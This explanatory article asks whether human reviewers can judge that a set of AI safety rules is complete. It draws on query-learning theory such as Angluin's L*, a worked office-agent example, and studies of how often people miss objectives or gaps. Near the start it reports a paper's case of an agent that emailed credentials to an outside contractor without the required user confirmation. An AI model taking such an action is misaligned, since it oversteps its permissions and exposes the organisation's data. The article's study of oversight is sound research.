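# Can people tell whether a set of safety rules is complete?

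## What it means to ask whether a safety rule set is complete

A safety rule set describes what an AI system must not do. Developers write some by hand, as policies for a chatbot or as instructions to an agent that handles files and email. In some research methods, a program instead derives the rules from a person's answers to its questions. In both cases, someone eventually has to judge whether the proposed rules cover everything they should. Reading the rules more closely does not settle this, because the question is about what they leave out. The person has to think of things the system could do, decide which would be unacceptable, and notice if the rules allow any of those.

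Query learning, a branch of the mathematical theory of learning, gives this question a precise form. It studies how a learner, usually an algorithm, can identify a hidden set by asking questions about it. Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) set out the kinds of question the field still uses.

A few terms carry over to safety rules with little change. A *behaviour* is one complete thing the system might do, such as a sequence of actions or a reply to a request. The *target*, U, is the set of behaviours that are in fact unacceptable. The proposed *rule set* forbids a set of behaviours, H, which is the learner's hypothesis about U. A *gap* is an unacceptable behaviour that the rule set permits (in U, not in H). An *overreach* is an acceptable behaviour that the rule set forbids (in H, not in U). The *oracle* answers the learner's questions. It is a program in most of the technical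 literature, but for safety rules it is usually a person.

### The questions a learner can ask

Angluin's paper defines six types of query, and four of them matter here.

| Query | What the learner asks | "Yes" means | Otherwise the oracle returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Is this one behaviour unacceptable? | The behaviour is in U | "No" |
| Equivalence | Is H exactly U? | No gaps and no overreach | A gap or an overreach |
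| Subset | Is everything H forbids really unacceptable? | No overreach | An overreach |
| Superset | Does H contain all of U? | No gaps | A gap |

If the oracle answers "no" to any of the last three queries, it returns a behaviour called a *counterexample*. Angluin also considers restricted versions of these queries, in which the oracle answers only yes or no.

"Does this capture everything unacceptable?" is called a superset query because a "yes" means that H is a superset of U. A plainer name is *completeness query*. The query detects gaps but not overreach, so a rule set that forbids the system to do anything at all passes it. To get a usable rule set, a learner therefore needs a check on overreach as well. Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues point out in *Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities* that a superset query and a subset query together confirm a hypothesis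 as surely as an equivalence query does. An equivalence query combines the two, but has the drawback that the oracle chooses which kind of error to report.

### An office agent and a rule with a gap

Suppose an office agent can take four actions: read a confidential file (r), anonymise what it has read (a), send something outside the organisation (s), or do anything else (o). A behaviour is a finite sequence of these actions. It is unacceptable if the agent sends after reading without anonymising in between. Somebody proposes a rule that forbids only r immediately followed by s.

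This toy example illustrates a current failure. *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI agents, describes an agent whose user asks it to help a colleague get access to a database. The agent reads the credentials from a configuration file and emails them to an outside contractor without asking anyone. This breaks a written policy that requires explicit user confirmation before any credentials leave the organisation.

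The target and the proposed rule can each be written as a finite automaton, a machine that reads a behaviour one action at a time, moves among a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the behaviour based on the state it ends in. In computer security, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* introduced automata to specify exactly the policies that a monitor can enforce by watching a system run.

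The target automaton has three states, *clean*, *holding* and *breached*, and the agent starts in clean. From clean, reading (r) leads to holding, while anonymising (a), sending (s) and o change nothing. From holding, a leads back to clean, s leads to breached, and r and o change nothing. No action leads out of breached, so the behaviour stays unacceptable whatever the agent does next.

The automaton for the proposed rule also has three states, *clean*, *just read* and *breached*, and all but one of its arrows are the same. The exception is that the action o leads from *just read* back to *clean*, so the earlier read of the file no longer matters once the agent has done something else.

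The shortest gap is r, o, s, in which the agent reads the file, checks a calendar, and sends the file out. It is the only gap among the 64 sequences of three actions, since the target contains nine of them and the rule forbids eight of those nine. Of the 256 sequences of four actions, the target contains 56 and the rule forbids 47 of those, which leaves nine gaps. The rule has no overreach, because every sequence with r immediately before s is unacceptable. An oracle who answers correctly would therefore say "yes" to a subset query about this rule, and would answer a completeness query with r, o, s or a longer gap.

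A stricter rule, "never send anything after reading a confidential file", has no gaps, so it passes the completeness query. But it fails the equivalence query because it forbids r, a, s, which is acceptable.

### The learning loop

L* alternates between querying single cases and proposing a whole rule set. The version here follows *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of Oxford lecture notes.

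The learner keeps a list of histories, which are sequences of actions the agent might have carried out so far, and a list of continuations, which are things it might do next. It treats two histories as the same state until some listed continuation produces an acceptable behaviour when added to one and an unacceptable behaviour when added to the other. The learner uses membership queries to check whether each resulting behaviour is acceptable. Once every listed history, extended by any single action, matches a history already on the list, the learner can build an automaton and propose it in an equivalence query. If the answer is yes, the process ends. Otherwise, the learner uses the counterexample it receives to find where the automaton wrongly merged two histories, and adds a new history and a new continuation to separate them.

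The run for the office agent is short. Both lists start with only the empty sequence. The learner queries the empty sequence and each of the four actions on its own, and gets the answer that all five are acceptable. Its first automaton has a single state and forbids nothing. The oracle rejects this automaton and returns the counterexample r, s.

The learner traces the counterexample through its automaton and finds that it had treated "after r" as the same as "at the start", although s is acceptable at the start and unacceptable after r. So it adds r to its histories and s to its continuations. To fill in the new entries, it queries the oracle about more sequences, including r, r, s (unacceptable), r, a, s (acceptable) and r, o, s (unacceptable). It also finds that r, s behaves like neither of its two histories, since that sequence is already unacceptable, and gives it its own state. The resulting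 automaton is the target, and the oracle answers "yes" to the second equivalence query. In all, the oracle has judged 22 single sequences and two whole rule sets.

The learner in this run queried the sequence r, o, s on its own. If the oracle had called that sequence acceptable, the learner would have drawn the o arrow back to clean and proposed the faulty rule above. The whole-rule question would then have been the only remaining way to catch the gap before the rule set was finished.

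Any two histories on the list lead to different states of the smallest automaton for U, so if that automaton has n states, the list never grows beyond n histories. Each rejected proposal adds at least one history. The learner therefore needs at most n equivalence queries, with up to n − 1 rejections before the final "yes". For a recent descendant of L*, *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) proves a bound of n − 1. If there are k possible actions and the longest counterexample has m actions, the lecture notes bound the number of membership queries by n²(1 + k) + n log₂ m. For the office agent, this bound is 48, and the learner used 22.

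The bound assumes a fixed list of actions, a target that some finite automaton can recognise, and correct answers to every query. A rule such as "do not mislead the user", applied to free text, meets neither of the first two conditions, so the bound does not apply to rules of that kind. The definitions of gap, overreach and completeness query still apply, because they require only a set of behaviours and a verdict on each.

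### Why questions about single cases do not replace it

People find it far easier to judge one case than a whole rule set, but asking only about single cases can take a huge number of questions, as Angluin's simplest lower bound shows. Suppose a situation has n yes-or-no features (n now counts features, not states), which makes 2ⁿ possible behaviours, and exactly one of them is unacceptable. Each time the oracle answers "acceptable", the learner can cross off one behaviour. In the worst case, the oracle truthfully gives that answer until one candidate remains, after 2ⁿ − 1 questions. For n = 20, this is 1,048,575 questions, which would take a reviewer 364 eight-hour days at ten seconds a judgement. On average, the learner needs about half as many questions.

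One completeness query achieves the same result. The learner proposes the empty rule set, which forbids nothing, and asks whether it is complete. The oracle must answer no and identify the gap, since only one exists.

Equivalence queries help most when they return a gap, meaning a harmful behaviour that the proposed rules miss. Angluin shows that adding equivalence and subset queries still leaves the learner needing 2ⁿ − 1 questions if every rule set it proposes must forbid exactly one behaviour. A wrong proposal then forbids a harmless behaviour and misses the harmful one. An unhelpful oracle can always report the harmless one, which tells the learner only what a membership query would have. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this. If the learner may propose the empty rule set, one query is enough. If the oracle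 picks between the two errors at random, each wrong proposal has an even chance of revealing the harmful behaviour, and the learner finishes after a few rounds on average.

Letting the learner propose any rule set helps well beyond this special case. For any finite collection of N candidate rule sets, the learner can propose a rule set that forbids whatever more than half of the remaining candidates forbid. Any counterexample then contradicts at least half of them, so about log₂ N equivalence queries are enough, or 20 for a million candidates. Angluin adds that keeping an explicit list of the candidates is infeasible in most domains, so choosing these few queries may take an enormous amount of computation.

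An oracle that says only "no, something is missing" helps a learner much less than one that names a missing case. An automaton with n + 2 states can recognise a single sequence of n yes-or-no symbols. Angluin proves that, to learn such an automaton, a learner with membership queries, subset queries and equivalence queries that return no counterexamples still needs 2ⁿ − 1 questions in the worst case. With n = 20, the automaton has 22 states and the worst case is 1,048,575 questions. L* would learn it with at most 22 equivalence queries and, provided no counterexample is longer than 20 symbols, roughly 1,550 membership queries, and almost all of this reduction comes from the oracle naming the case.

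When behaviours can be of any length, as with the office agent, judging single cases is not enough, however many are judged. For example, a rule might forbid sending after reading only when fewer than fifty actions come between the two. This rule agrees with the target on every sequence of up to 51 actions, but it wrongly allows r followed by fifty o's and then s. For any finite list of cases the oracle has judged, some faulty rule of this sort fits all the answers. A learner can exclude it only if it knows in advance how large the target automaton might be.

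Angluin called an oracle that answers both membership and equivalence queries a "minimally adequate teacher". According to *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026), she considered a teacher adequate only if its answers let a learner succeed with a number of queries that grows polynomially, which rules out growth like 2ⁿ.

### What the oracle must be able to do

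A program can often serve as an adequate teacher with little effort. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) describes the teacher as already having the target, usually as an automaton. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, built such a teacher for a language model that had to work out hidden text patterns from examples. Their program holds the true pattern, computes every string on which the model's guess differs from it, and returns a selection of those strings. On the hardest tasks in two collections, the model's success rate rose from 3.2% to 38.1% and from 38.9% to 74.1%, compared with ordinary prompting. The method also had the model reflect on its errors and repair its guesses, so counterexamples do not account for the whole gain. A person judging safety rules has no such record of the target to consult,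 and if one existed in a form that a program could compare with H, nobody would need to learn the target.

To judge whether a rule set is complete, a person first needs to see all the behaviours at once. One example is enough to show that the set is incomplete, and anyone can check that example. But a claim that the set is complete covers every behaviour the system could produce, so nobody can check it without repeating the search. In the office example, the search requires noticing one misplaced arrow, which is easy with both automata side by side and much harder for someone who has only the sentence "do not send a confidential file immediately after reading it".

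Angluin already doubted that people could do this. She thought it reasonable to ask a domain expert to classify cases, but wrote that "it may be unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence queries" from one, and suggested testing the hypothesis on random samples instead. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, drop equivalence queries for the same reason. Their example is a service robot that must deliver each object it picks up before it picks up another. The user knows this rule and can say whether a given run was acceptable, but cannot be expected to judge whether a logical formula captures the rule. Both doubts are plausible, but they come from algorithm designers rather than from tests on people, and Roy and Huang ran their experiments with a simulated teacher.

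The oracle also needs a settled target, which the theory assumes by fixing U before the first question. Angluin describes an early debugging system by Ehud Shapiro that likewise assumes its user has in mind a complete model of what the program should do and can say, for instance, whether 3 is a member of the list [1, 2]. That assumption is reasonable for list membership but less so for confidentiality. Suppose the o in r, o, s was the agent writing a two-line summary of the file, with no names in it. A reviewer may not have a view on that until the case comes up, and may then decide it in a way that conflicts with an earlier answer. No H can then fit all the answers.

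A person can have a settled target without being able to put it into words. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) has a language model infer safety rules from an oracle that reports only whether each action was dangerous. He argues that flagging danger differs from writing rules, since a reviewer can flag that pushing a box caused a violation without being able to explain that the danger depends on the direction of the push. Recognising a violation on sight is enough to answer a membership query, but to answer a completeness query the reviewer has to come up with the violation first. Gallego also grants that his oracle is idealised even for the easier task, because it matches the true safety objective apart from noise he adds deliberately, responds immediately after every step, and is never adversarial.

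Finally, the oracle has to be strictly honest. Angluin lets it choose any counterexample, however unhelpful, and a learning method counts as successful only if it works whatever the choice. But the oracle may not say anything false, and "yes" has to mean that no gap exists. A reviewer can't answer "yes" just because they looked for a while and found nothing, or because the rules seem good enough to ship. Braverman and colleagues relax this requirement because they want to model systems that companies deploy and then revise when users complain. In their version, the environment must accept a hypothesis that is exactly right, but it may also accept one that is merely sufficient. That is a realistic reading of "yes" for a deployed product, but it removes the inference that L* relies on when it stops, which is that a rule set the oracle has accepted is the target.

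## What a wrong answer does to the learner

L* is guaranteed to find the target only if every answer it gets is true. A reviewer can break that condition by accepting a rule set that has a gap (a *false yes*), reporting a counterexample that is not one, or misjudging a single behaviour. The harm depends largely on whether a later answer can still expose the mistake.

### Three mistakes in the office example

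Suppose the learner proposes the faulty rule that forbids sending only immediately after reading, and the reviewer answers "exactly right". L* stops and returns that rule, which still permits the sequence r, o, s and all sequences with longer gaps between reading and sending. Because the learner asks nothing more, no later answer can reveal the mistake. Someone has to find it by other means, perhaps after the agent has leaked a file.

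After a false counterexample, the learner works from bad evidence. Suppose it has proposed the correct three-state automaton, but the reviewer misreads a log and reports r, o, a, s as unacceptable. The learner has already been told that r, a, s is acceptable, so it attributes the difference to the o and splits the *holding* state in two. Its next automaton has four states and wrongly forbids both r, o, a, s and r, o, a, o, s. The reviewer can still object to this overreach at the next equivalence query. But if the reviewer stands by the wrong verdict and answers everything else correctly, the learner has to make an exception for that one sequence, and the smallest automaton that does so has eight states. The opposite mistake, reporting a rightly forbidden sequence as acceptable, would open a gap in a correct rule set.

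A wrong answer to a membership query misleads the learner earlier. In the office run, calling r, o, s acceptable would have led L* to the faulty rule. That one answer creates 65 gaps among the sequences of up to five actions, because L* generalises from each answer to every sequence that passes through the same state. A later counterexample can still expose the mistake, but if the counterexample is r, o, s itself, the learner then has two contradictory answers for the same sequence. Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, point out that the usual algorithms cannot easily recover from such a conflict. They propose a framework that is built around a record of all observations and works with any existing learner, and they tested it in over 18,000 scenarios with noisy or changing systems.

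### What one "yes" is worth

Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the reviewer names a gap when there is one. The numbers that follow are assumed for illustration, not measured.

Suppose a rule set needs ten corrections, and the learner can make each one only after the reviewer names another gap. If d is 0.8 every time, the chance that the reviewer reports all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and the learner hears of 3.6 gaps on average before the process ends. The chance rises to 0.60 with d = 0.95 and to about 0.90 with d = 0.99. Holding d constant probably overstates these chances, because the gaps that remain after several rounds are likely to be harder to spot. The ten are corrections rather than behaviours, since one counterexample can close many gaps at once, as r, s did in the office run.

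Bayes' rule shows how much a "yes" should raise confidence that a rule set is complete. Suppose that 20 of every 100 proposed rule sets are complete, that reviewers always accept a complete one, and that d = 0.5. Reviewers then say "yes" to all 20 complete rule sets and to 40 of the 80 incomplete ones. One "yes" therefore raises the probability that a rule set is complete from 0.2 to 20/60, or one third.

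If three reviewers make mistakes independently, all three will approve an eighth of the 80 incomplete rule sets, or 10. The probability that a rule set they all approve is complete is then 20/30, or two thirds. But if the reviewers share a blind spot, they all miss the same 40 incomplete rule sets, and the probability stays at one third.

Most panels presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a quarter of the incomplete rule sets have only gaps that nobody on the panel would think of, and each reviewer independently has a 2/3 chance of catching each of the rest. Each reviewer's overall detection rate is still 0.5.

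| Unanimous yeses | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

When reviewers share some of their errors, adding more reviewers cannot raise the probability that a passing rule set is complete above one half, because 20 incomplete sets always pass along with the 20 complete ones.

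### When repetition and voting help

Repeating a query helps if the reviewer might catch a gap they missed before. Suppose the learner puts each completeness query to a reviewer with d = 0.8 three times, and the answers are independent. The chance that the reviewer misses a given gap all three times is 0.008, and the chance of getting through all ten corrections rises from 0.11 to 0.92. If the reviewer overlooks the same gaps each time, the chance of getting through all ten stays at 0.11.

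Majority voting works well for membership queries. If three reviewers independently misjudge 10% of cases, their majority misjudges 2.8%. For completeness queries, majority voting can increase errors. If three independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of recognizing that a rule set is incomplete (d = 0.3), a majority recognizes it only 22% of the time, which is worse than one reviewer alone. If one named gap is enough to reject the rule set, the panel catches 66% of incomplete sets. Anyone can check a named gap, so a single confirmed gap should outweigh any number of answers that the set is complete.

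A learner can also treat a "yes" as evidence for a proposal and keep asking. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017), in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, give each candidate a weight. After every answer, their algorithm multiplies the weights of the candidates that fit the answer by p, the probability that an answer is correct, and the other weights by 1 − p. For a million candidates, the main term of their bound is about 72 queries when p = 0.8 and 686 when p = 0.6, compared with 20 when all answers are correct. At the end, the algorithm proposes each surviving candidate repeatedly and accepts one that the user confirms at least half the time. With one survivor and a 5% allowance for failure, this final check takes 26 repetitions at p = 0.8.

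Wrong answers in this model may be deliberately misleading, but p must exceed one half and each answer must be independent of the others. A reviewer who misses half of all incomplete rule sets does not meet the first condition, and asking the same person 26 times whether the rules are complete hardly gives 26 independent answers.

Work with machine oracles also often assumes that the oracle's answers are independent. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) uses a language model to choose among candidate programs. On one set of programming problems, OpenAI's o1-mini named an input that separated a correct program from an incorrect one with probability 0.72 or 0.61, depending on which model had written the programs. Assuming independent answers, the paper calculates a chance above 0.9 of noticing that something is wrong when at least five candidates are incorrect. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology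 Alignment* (2025), on matching terms between two vocabularies, simulates experts who err at random on up to 30% of questions, but acknowledges that real experts' errors are less evenly spread.

An experiment with L* shows why the pattern of errors matters. Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, generated several hundred random automata, distorted their answers, and tested whether L* could recover the originals. Their version of L* used random samples instead of equivalence queries. When they flipped verdicts at random, the learned automaton was very often closer to the original than the distorted answers were. They then distorted the answers systematically, by giving each action a number and also accepting every sequence whose running total was zero or less, and L* learned something closer to the distorted version.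 This is because a systematic error, unlike random ones, adds a regularity that L* can learn.

A reviewer with a misconception introduces this kind of regularity. Someone who believes that a calendar check makes it safe to send a file will answer every membership query according to that faulty rule, then confirm the rule when the learner proposes it. These answers don't conflict with each other, so a consistency check would not detect the error.

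### What learning theory can tolerate

*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) studies the case where asking again doesn't help because the oracle always repeats its first answer. In a *limited* membership query, the oracle may reply "I don't know". In a *malicious* one, it may reply falsely. An adversary chooses which behaviours get the bad answers, but the number of those behaviours plus their total length can be at most L. One wrong verdict on the sequence r, o, s adds 4 to this total, one for the sequence and three for its actions.

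They prove that finite automata remain learnable even when some membership answers are false, in time that grows polynomially with L and the usual parameters. This is possible because an automaton with a few exceptions added is still fairly small, like the eight-state one above. The allowance suits scattered slips much better than misconceptions. The reviewer with the belief about calendar checks misjudges 65 of the sequences of up to five actions. These use up 379 of the allowance, and the total grows without limit as longer sequences are included.

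The proof also assumes that the oracle answers every equivalence query correctly. This lets the learner resolve any conflict, since a counterexample that contradicts an earlier membership answer shows that the earlier answer was wrong. For safety rules, this assumes away the hardest part of the problem, because Angluin had doubted that an expert could answer equivalence queries.

The same paper supports letting reviewers abstain. Anything a learner can learn efficiently despite false membership answers can also be learned efficiently despite "I don't know" answers. Nobody had settled whether the reverse is true, and for one class of targets false answers raise the number of queries by more than any polynomial factor. In the looser version of the model, the final hypothesis may classify the "I don't know" cases either way. That is reasonable for a blurred image that is neither a 5 nor a 7.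 But a safety rule set has to either permit or forbid the unclear behaviour, and permitting it could leave a gap.

A reviewer who cannot judge a case may still know how it relates to another. In *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (2026), the oracle can answer that if one sequence belongs to the target, so does another. For example, a reviewer might be unsure whether the agent may send a summary of a confidential file, but certain that if sending the summary is unacceptable, sending the whole file is too. The oracle can also use such an implication to reject a proposed rule set that forbids the summary and permits the file.

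Braverman and colleagues relax the assumptions about whole-rule questions. They allow the oracle to accept a proposal before the learner has found the exact target, and they limit how unhelpful the counterexamples can be. A *symmetric* oracle picks its counterexample based on the two sets being compared, regardless of which is the proposal and which is the target. One of their examples works like a reviewer with a fixed checklist. It goes through a list of cases in order, returns the first on which the two sets differ, and accepts if it finds none.

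They prove that for any finite collection of candidates, some learner reaches acceptance after an expected number of rounds proportional to the collection's Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the length of the longest series of questions for which every possible pattern of answers fits some candidate, where each question may depend on the earlier answers. It is never more than log₂ of the number of candidates and can be far less.

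The theorem guarantees that the process ends soon, but not that it ends without gaps. With the checklist, a gap that is not on the list remains after the final "yes". The theory also requires every counterexample to be genuine, so it doesn't cover false ones. It doesn't cover completeness queries either, because they return only gaps, and swapping the proposal and the target turns a gap into an overreach.

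### When people answered the questions

The 1997 paper was partly a response to a failed experiment by Eric Baum and Kevin Lang. Their query method had done well when a program gave the answers. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* reports that the method could learn artificial target networks far more complicated than those covered by a proof. For comparison, Baum and Lang trained networks on the larger problems with backpropagation, the standard method, but after 150 hours these fitted only 90% of the training data.

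In 1992 Baum and Lang applied a query method to handwritten digits, with people answering the queries. The algorithm starts with images of two different digits, say a 5 and a 7, and searches the blends between them for the point where one turns into the other. According to Angluin and colleagues, the people had to classify random-looking blurs and gave very inconsistent answers. The original paper, as quoted in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015), describes a different procedure. Baum and Lang expected typed labels to be error-prone, so they had the test subject scan through the blends with a mouse and click on an image that seemed barely recognisable.

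The results were poor. Three methods that learned from additional labelled digits did better, and so did a baseline that asked no questions and placed the boundary halfway between the two starting images. The only method that did worse drew a randomly oriented boundary through the midpoint. Baum and Lang concluded that the question was beyond human competence.

Bary objects that many researchers drew too broad a lesson from this. Finding the exact boundary between two digits is unintuitive, and other questions might suit people better. The algorithm also didn't use additional real examples. *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models* (2017) gives her objection some support. It again had a person mark boundaries, this time among images produced by a generative model. After ten questions, this worked about as well as having the person label single images, with scores out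 of 10 differing by at most 0.3 points on all three image sets. When an algorithm answered the questions instead of the person, scores were 0.3 to 0.6 points higher.

These studies tested perception, so they are weak evidence of how well people judge policies. They are relevant to L*'s queries, because L* generates its own sequences and may give a reviewer cases that no real agent would produce. Bary describes a proposal by other researchers to ask only about small changes to real examples. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, restricts equivalence queries in a similar way, so that the oracle compares the hypothesis with the target only near a given example. The oracle then has much less to search. But if an attacker can alter an input by more than the query covers, for many kinds of target no learner can guarantee robustness under every data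 distribution.

### Experts who confirm false claims

The *attribute exploration* algorithm breaks the whole-rule question into smaller general claims. Each claim is that everything with certain properties also has certain others, and an expert either confirms it or gives a counterexample. Baader and Sertkaya illustrate this with countries in *Usability Issues in Description Logic Knowledge Base Completion*. The first claim is that all German-speaking countries are coastal EU members, which is false because Austria has no coast. Switzerland is a counterexample to the weaker claim that they are all EU members, and Turkey to the claim that all Mediterranean countries are coastal EU members. The expert confirms that all coastal German-speaking countries are EU members, since the only two are Germany and Belgium. The expert doesn't have to confirm that Mediterranean countries are coastal, because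 that follows from the definitions. These four answers settle every implication among the four properties.

Each "yes" in this process is still a claim about all cases, so the expert can miss an exception. Baader and Sertkaya tried the method with biologists on a database of human protein phosphatases, a family of enzymes, and found that the experts sometimes made errors. In *Explaining User Errors in Description Logic Knowledge Base Completion*, Sertkaya describes the errors as confirming claims that were not true in the domain, so they are false yeses on a small scale. Neither paper gives an error rate.

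The software can detect such an error by itself only if the confirmed claims contradict the rest of the database. Otherwise an expert has to notice that the database now implies something false. Sertkaya's method then traces the cause. It starts with all the confirmed claims and removes them one at a time, restoring a claim only if the false conclusion no longer follows without it. The remaining claims are a minimal set that together imply the false conclusion, and if the original database was sound, at least one of them is wrong.

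This takes one logical check per confirmed claim. Finding the smallest such set is much harder, because deciding whether there is one of at most a given size is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. There can also be many minimal sets. In one of Sertkaya's constructions, 30 claims yield 1,024 of them. Once the expert has identified the wrong answer, Baader and Sertkaya's improved procedure keeps the later answers that the expert marks as correct instead of starting again.

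In the office example, a reviewer might overlook r, a, r, s, where the agent reads again after anonymising, and confirm that every sequence in which the agent anonymises is acceptable. Sertkaya's method could trace the permission for r, a, r, s back to that answer, but only after someone noticed that the rules permit this sequence.

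## How often people miss gaps

The calculations in the previous section used assumed detection rates. Researchers have measured related rates by asking people to list their own goals, to judge whether a formal specification rules out every bad outcome, and to check the tests in a coding benchmark. Each task is similar in some way to reviewing an AI safety policy, but the measured rates do not directly apply to that review.

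### Listing everything that matters

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested whether people can list everything they want from an important decision. In the first study, business students imagined choosing an MBA programme and wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a list of 28, which the researchers had compiled by brainstorming and talking to earlier students. Finally, they matched their own objectives to the ticked items. A ticked item with no match was something the student cared about but had not thought of.

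The researchers repeated the procedure with two other groups. In all three, people had missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked.

| Decision | Usable participants | Objectives ticked | Thought of unaided | Only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Study 2: executive MBA programme | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Study 3: summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

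Many of the missed objectives were important. When the students in Study 1 ranked their objectives, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first. They may have favoured the objectives they remembered writing, so in Study 2 the researchers waited a week before asking for the ranking. This time 79% had missed at least one of their top five, and 35% had missed the one they ranked first.

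Students in Study 3 were choosing an internship at the time. They had a week to think, received a reminder halfway through, and could consult other people. On average, they rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9, compared with 7.4 for those they had thought of. They rated a decoy objective that no student had mentioned at only 2.9, so they were not rating everything highly.

The students' lists may have been even less complete than they appeared, because students matched items generously. One counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for meeting senior managers. On the other hand, some may have ticked extra items to look thorough. Bond and colleagues think this is unlikely because the answers were anonymous and the students rated the missed items as important.

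The study could not detect relevant objectives that students failed to recognise, because an objective counted as relevant only if the student ticked it. But it does show that people asked for a complete list leave out things they already care about. Safety reviewers may also leave out harmful behaviours that they would recognise if they saw them.

The same paper describes a company where people had more help. Keeney interviewed 12 executives about what objectives to set for Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen acquisitions. Each interview took about an hour and included prompts about customers, shareholders and society. Each executive then received a written list of the objectives they had named and could add to it. The combined lists contained 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed that these described what the company wanted. On average, an executive had named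 14 of them, or 36%. Only one had named more than half, and only one had named anything to do with society.

The paper records which objectives each executive named, so the gain from adding a second or third person can be calculated. Two executives picked at random would together have named 23 of the 39 objectives on average, three would have named 28, and six 35. Pooling separate lists therefore helps a great deal. But the 39 include only objectives that at least one of the 12 executives named, so the calculation leaves out any that all of them missed.

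### Reviewing a list that already exists

A person answering a completeness query sees a proposed rule set and has to notice what it lacks. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied a similar problem with fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways something can go wrong into branches. Their tree showed reasons a car might fail to start, and they varied which branches people saw.

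The abstract of *Fault Trees* describes people as "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Splitting one branch into two made its cause seem more important to people, while adding detail had only small effects. If people read safety policies the same way, they may think a topic is more serious because the policy divides it into two sections, and they may not think of topics the policy omits.

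Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, tested what happens when people check their own lists for omissions. They had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship, and the students named 6.4 on average. They then randomly assigned each student one of six instructions. The simplest was to review the list and add anything missing, and only 20% of the students given it added anything. Students in the 2008 study had missed about half of their objectives for the same kind of decision, so most of the other 80% probably left an incomplete list unchanged.

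The other five instructions began with a warning to students that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more with a little extra thought.

| Instruction | Students who added something | Average number added |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 20% | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any others | 88% | 2.77 |
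| Warning, then add at least three | 87% | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 94% | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 87% | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any others under four category names | 81% | 3.56 |

The warning made students more than four times as likely to add objectives, and a higher target made them add more. Students rated the additions about as important as their original objectives. Bond and colleagues recommend telling people their list is incomplete and asking them to roughly double it.

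This suggests that telling reviewers of safety rules "Rule sets like this usually have gaps; find five" should work better than asking them "Is anything missing?" But nearly all the students probably had something to add, so the experiment does not show how the warning affects someone whose list is already complete. The warning might lead that person to invent gaps, so a second reviewer should check each one proposed.

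### Category names and examples

People miss objectives partly because they concentrate on a few areas. Bond and colleagues divided each master list from their 2008 studies into four categories. In the first study, students thought of 2.60 objectives on average in the category they covered best and 0.58 in the one they covered worst. If the omissions had been spread evenly, the figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36. When the researchers asked another group why they had missed objectives, 49% described thinking too narrowly and 36% described not thinking hard enough.

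Prompting people with category names has had mixed results. In one study, 20 doctoral students listed their objectives for a dissertation topic and then tried again under five headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating". On average, they added 4.5 objectives but still missed 9.4 of the 21.9 that they later ticked on the master list. The study had no comparison group that tried again without headings.

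In a second study of 158 students, those who saw category names from the start listed 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those who had no help. But both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 they had missed, so the categories made the lists longer but not more complete. In the internship study, adding category names to the warning made no significant difference either. Most of the improvement seems to have come from trying again and knowing that the first list was probably incomplete.

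Of the 158 students, those who saw four sample objectives before writing their own later recognised an average of 10.8 that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. Memory researchers have found a similar effect, called *part-list cueing*, in which seeing some items from a list makes it harder to recall the others.

In a completeness query, the reviewer normally reads the proposed rules before looking for gaps. The rules may act like the sample objectives and keep the reviewer's attention on harms they already cover. Bond and colleagues advise people to make their own list before consulting a template or discussing the decision with a group. A safety reviewer could similarly list unacceptable behaviours before seeing the rules, then check whether the rules forbid each one.

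### Judging whether a specification rules out every loss

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people a question very close to a completeness query. Participants judged whether every plan that obeyed a specification would win a simplified game of capture the flag for the blue team. To win, blue had to fetch the flag, bring it home, and avoid any red players, who never moved. Each participant saw the starting position on a grid and the specification, which limited blue's movements and was written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when.

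Here a behaviour is a plan, U is the set of plans that do not win, and H is the set of plans that the specification forbids. If every permitted plan wins, H contains all of U. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that it allowed a loss, or that it forbade every plan. They did not have to produce a losing plan, so their task was easier than naming a gap.

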